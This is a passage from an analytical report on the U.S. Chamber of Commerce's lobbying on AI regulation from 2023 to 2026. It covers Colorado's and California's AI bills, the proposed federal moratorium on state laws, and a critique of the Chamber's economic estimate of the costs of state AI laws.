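The Commission recommended enforcing existing laws first, such as those against discrimination, and passing new, risk-based laws only to fill gaps. It said existing agencies should coordinate and draw on their expertise in each field, and lawmakers should encourage "soft law," meaning nonbinding guidance such as best practices. The Commission urged caution because detailed laws can go out of date quickly.

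Much of the report is about other subjects. The Commission called for more teaching about AI in schools, public and private money for retraining workers, and changes to the H-1B visa to bring in more skilled immigrants. It also wanted more resources for the patent office to help it review AI patent applications faster. It recommended heavy investment in testing military AI and said the United States should follow existing international law as it develops AI-enabled weapons.

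Reuters' *US Chamber of Commerce calls for AI regulation* (2023) called the report a departure from the Chamber's "typical anti-regulatory stance," and Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023) used the same description. It was striking for a business lobby to ask for rules when Congress had proposed few. ChatGPT had also made lawmakers nervous about national security and education.

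The change was smaller than the headlines suggest. The Chamber had favored a risk-based approach since 2019, and the preference for existing law and voluntary guidance matched Crenshaw's testimony. The warning about the consequences of not regulating was new, and the Chamber worded it a little more cautiously than its Commission did. The Commission warned of "a failure to regulate AI" in its report, while the Chamber wrote of a "failure to smartly regulate AI" in its press release, *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023).

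Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomed the report in the institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward* and highlighted its advice to regulate only "as necessary." He had been one of the commissioners, as he noted in Technology Liberation Front's *US Chamber AI Commission Launches* (2023), so he was not a neutral judge.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had already raised the main objection to this approach at the September hearing. He asked whether it was naive to think that AI guidance could stay voluntary indefinitely, and whether businesses would at some point need clarity about what the law required. Tabassi replied that NIST does not regulate and that companies would use the framework if they found it valuable. The Commission accepted that some binding laws might be necessary, but a rule to act only "as necessary" does not specify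 who decides when they are.

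## The campaign against state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Crenshaw's lobbying registrations in Virginia reflect his turn toward state AI laws. In January 2021 he registered to lobby on privacy and named two bills for the state's Consumer Data Protection Act, both of which passed, according to VPAP's *US Chamber of Commerce*. In October 2024 he registered for the Chamber to lobby only on AI legislation. His colleague Michael Richards registered three days later and was the Chamber's principal contact in the state, according to VPAP. In December 2025 Crenshaw registered for the Chamber again, this time to lobby on AI, privacy, data centers, and general technology issues.

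Virginia's legislature soon took up an AI bill, HB 2094. Crenshaw told members of a subcommittee that the bill could harm the tools small businesses rely on and did too little to protect those acting in good faith from liability. On February 19, Crenshaw (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the bill and called for a thorough review of how it would work with existing Virginia law. The bill failed, and Crenshaw and Richards (2025) later counted Virginia among the states that had "fortunately" rejected proposals like Colorado's.

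### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, was the first law in the country to regulate AI so broadly. It covered systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have applied to software that screens résumés but not to software that recommends films, according to the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise. The Chamber had made much the same distinction since 2019 in calling for a risk-based approach.

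Companies using such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system every year, tell people when AI helped decide something important about them, and let them challenge the result. They could have shown reasonable care by running a program consistent with the NIST framework, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Crenshaw had praised that framework to Congress as voluntary guidance, and the Colorado law would have given companies a legal reason to follow it. Violations could have cost up to $20,000 each, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

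The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it through without properly assessing its effects. Colorado legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the duty of care, the annual assessments and every mention of algorithmic discrimination, leaving that problem to existing civil rights laws, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It covers more kinds of software than the old one but fewer kinds of decisions. The FTC still thought the state had not narrowed the law enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

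California's SB 1047 instead addressed the danger that the most powerful AI models might contribute to catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks. It would have required their developers to take safety measures, including building in a way to shut a model down completely. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of opponents, called the bill's demands unrealistic and its liability rules "untenable." In an August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

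Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and he asked for a bill about high-risk uses instead, Fortune (2024) reported. Some members of Congress had also urged a veto, citing AI work already under way in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). That Congress, which ended in January 2025, passed none of the more than 150 AI bills its members introduced, by the Common Sense Institute's count.

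### The moratorium

The Chamber's main ally in the Senate was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. In September 2024, Crenshaw (2024) wrote about a Chamber event in Houston where Cruz urged the country to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s. Crenshaw made the same comparison on May 8, 2025, after Cruz spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), he said Cruz was right and called for "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation," and a national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws.

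The internet grew quickly under light regulation, but that approach also left the United States without a general privacy law, which Crenshaw has spent years asking Congress to pass.

That spring the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Richards (2025) defended it in June as a way to give Congress time to write a national framework. The Chamber also joined other trade groups and many local chambers in signing a letter that "strongly" backed a ten-year ban on state and local AI rules (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

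A moratorium would have given Congress time to act without requiring it to do so. If Congress had passed nothing, people would have had only older, general laws to protect them for a decade. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, warned in *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* that the ban would block laws already on the books. It was especially worried about employers that use software to choose whom to interview, hire and promote.

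Cruz tried to save the moratorium by allowing state laws on children's safety and online privacy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, so almost every Republican rejected a measure the Chamber had strongly supported. House Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defense bill that fall but backed off, according to DC Journal.

Cruz released his own framework in September, along with the SANDBOX Act, the first bill under it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). Roll Call reported that the bill would let AI companies ask for long waivers from federal regulations. Large technology companies liked the bill, but consumer advocates did not. Waiving federal rules would not address differing state laws, which were Crenshaw's main complaint.

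### The executive order and the 2026 agenda

President Donald Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. According to DC Journal, the order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The commerce secretary is to identify laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. Trump also told advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

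In a December 11 statement, Crenshaw commended Trump but said it was "essential" for Congress to make a national policy permanent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). He had good reason to want more than an order, because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, the courts may reject the administration's lawsuits, and a later president can revoke the order. Until the courts decide, companies have to guess which state laws will survive. Business professor Thomas Hemphill's DC Journal article on the order quotes Scott Babwah Brennen, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, as saying that regulatory uncertainty harms innovation more than complicated compliance does. If Brennen is right, the order may at first have worsened the problem Crenshaw wanted it to solve.

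*2026 Chamber Technology Priorities*, C_TEC's agenda for the year, begins with AI. It calls on Congress to stop states from passing sweeping AI laws and to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards. Where those leave gaps, it recommends risk-based rules like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against sharing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. The agenda also supports public computing resources for AI research and a federal privacy law that would override state laws. In a web version under his own name, Crenshaw noted growing local hostility to data centers over energy and the environment, which helps explain why data centers were among his subjects in Virginia.

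Crenshaw (2026) wrote that the question of how to give small businesses certainty while state laws on AI and privacy contradict each other "eclipsed the rest" at the Chamber's Technology Leadership Summit in March, and that nearly every speaker wanted clearer federal rules. The speakers he quoted were two Republican members of Congress, a Treasury official and executives from Zebra Technologies, Coinbase and Cognizant, none of whom ran a small business. The executive from Zebra, which makes barcode scanners, said that 50 sets of rules would make it harder for his company to grow. That is believable for a national company, but it is little evidence of how state laws affect a local shop.

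Officials more senior than Crenshaw have also spoken for the Chamber on AI at important moments. When the White House released a National Policy Framework for AI on March 20, Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, welcomed it in a statement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). On June 30, Marty Durbin testified for the Chamber before a House subcommittee, calling in his written testimony for a national, risk-based framework that would use existing laws first (Durbin, 2026).

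On August 5 Crenshaw wrote to Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, about bills to protect children online. In the letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) again put a national privacy law first. Crenshaw asked for clear duties, enforcement by public agencies instead of private lawsuits, and a single national standard. His call for a single standard went further than Trump's order, which had left child safety to the states.

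The Senate Commerce Committee approved four such bills by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Three concerned AI: the Youth AI Privacy Act, the CHATBOT Act and a bill on the safety of AI toys. Crenshaw's letter dealt with online protections in general and did not discuss chatbots or toys.

Other Chamber officials led its AI events that autumn. In October, members of its Small Business Council told Congress how AI was helping them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026). Later that month, two senior vice presidents, Courtney Felts and Tom Sullivan, hosted a forum in North Carolina. They presented a survey in which 47 percent of small businesses said AI was creating jobs at their firms and 6 percent said it had led to cuts, according to the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Hosted Small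 Business AI Forum* (2026). The survey covers only small firms, so it does not measure AI's effect on jobs across the economy.

### The $50 billion estimate

In its 2026 priorities, the Chamber claims, without citing a source, that sweeping laws in states like Colorado and California could reduce GDP by more than $50 billion and eliminate a quarter of a million jobs. The GDP figure almost certainly comes from the November 2025 article by Crenshaw and Richards, who estimated that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030 if Colorado's original requirements applied nationwide.

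They built on *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study of Colorado alone written for the Common Sense Institute. The study used a commercial economic model called REMI. A user enters a change, such as higher costs for hospitals, and the model calculates the effects on jobs, investment and output across the economy.

Young and colleagues assumed that production costs would rise 1 percent for companies that use AI in six industries: finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. In the model, this left Colorado with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. They chose 1 percent because they had little data, considered the figure conservative, and wanted to show that even a small cost could do serious damage. They did not derive it from what companies would have to spend to comply.

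Their results for AI developers vary widely with such choices. Colorado would have 328 fewer jobs in 2030 if the law reduced only venture capital investment, and 30,359 fewer if it slowed the growth of the whole technology sector by 40 percent.

The $53.7 billion figure rests on a different assumption, a 1 percent loss of productivity. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "projects" this loss for Colorado, but it did not. Young and colleagues took the 1 percent from a Florida study by the James Madison Institute (2025), acknowledged that it was an assumption, and calculated what would follow if the same loss occurred in Colorado. They also explained that the loss meant a missed gain in productivity from AI, not a decline. Crenshaw and Richards therefore presented an assumption as a finding and then applied it to the whole country.

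The Florida study used the same 1 percent and estimated that the state alone would lose $38 billion a year and 54,000 jobs. Florida has roughly 6 percent of the national economy, yet the Chamber's national estimate is only about 1.4 times as large in dollars, though it is 13 times as large in jobs. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because a business that moves from Florida to Georgia is a loss to Florida but not to the country. Still, estimates that differ this much despite sharing an assumption are a weak basis for a precise national figure.

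The 2026 priorities' figure of a quarter of a million jobs is harder to trace. It matches neither the November article's estimate of 713,000 jobs nor its smaller estimate of 92,000, which is based on a 0.17 percent slowdown in small businesses' AI investment.

Even if the figures were right, they would not measure the cost of a patchwork, because Crenshaw and Richards imagined every state with Colorado's rules, which would mean one standard nationwide. The California privacy costs that Crenshaw cited in North Dakota did not measure the cost of a patchwork either.

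The estimate also omits the benefits. Young and colleagues mostly left out effects on consumers, although they assumed that residents would bear costs too. If the law had stopped a faulty program from rejecting qualified job applicants, for example, the total would not include the gains to the applicants or the employer.

The article's survey evidence is more direct. In the Chamber's 2025 survey, 65 percent of small businesses worried that differing state laws would raise their legal and compliance costs, up 14 percentage points from the year before, CIO Dive reported. A third of owners said that rules like Colorado's and California's would make them cut back on AI. The worry is real, but owners may not know which rules would apply to them. Colorado's original law exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global.

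### The case for state laws

Supporters of state laws argue that people need protection now and Congress has not provided it. S&P Global reported that Consumer Reports, the ACLU of Colorado and the state's AFL-CIO defended Colorado's original law, arguing that companies increasingly use hidden algorithms. In Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), the law's sponsors presented it as a set of reasonable standards for transparency and accountability. Some conservatives also see value in state laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* recommends the AI laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025 as a starting point for Congress.

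Critics also dispute the size of the patchwork. Crenshaw and Richards cited more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, and Bradley used a similar number. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) checked a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 bills and found that very few had become law. Companies' lawyers may still have to follow bills that fail. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, counted only 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, according to DC Journal, and found that legislators were moving from sweeping laws toward narrower ones about transparency.

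The Chamber replies that it accepts targeted rules. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that AI needs "responsible regulations and safeguards" and that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. Yet three months earlier, Crenshaw had asked Congress to override state privacy laws.

They objected that Colorado's law was sweeping and subjective. They said it concerned discrimination against "forms of political expression," which is an odd description because the law addresses bias on grounds such as race, age and disability. Durbin later told Congress that AI used in health care, housing and employment deserves closer oversight than AI used for routine business analysis. Colorado's law covered decisions in all three of those areas, so the Chamber's real disagreement was over how much the state required of companies, and whether a state should require it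 at all.

The Chamber has often accepted regulation in general while opposing specific bills, as it did with SB 24-205 and SB 1047. In May 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told Polis that "guardrails can be appropriate" when they are narrow and address proven harms, and asked him to veto HB26-1210, a bill to restrict the use of algorithms in setting prices and wages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Crenshaw and Durbin both hold up as a model, places no duties on employers, lenders or insurers that use AI to make decisions about people.
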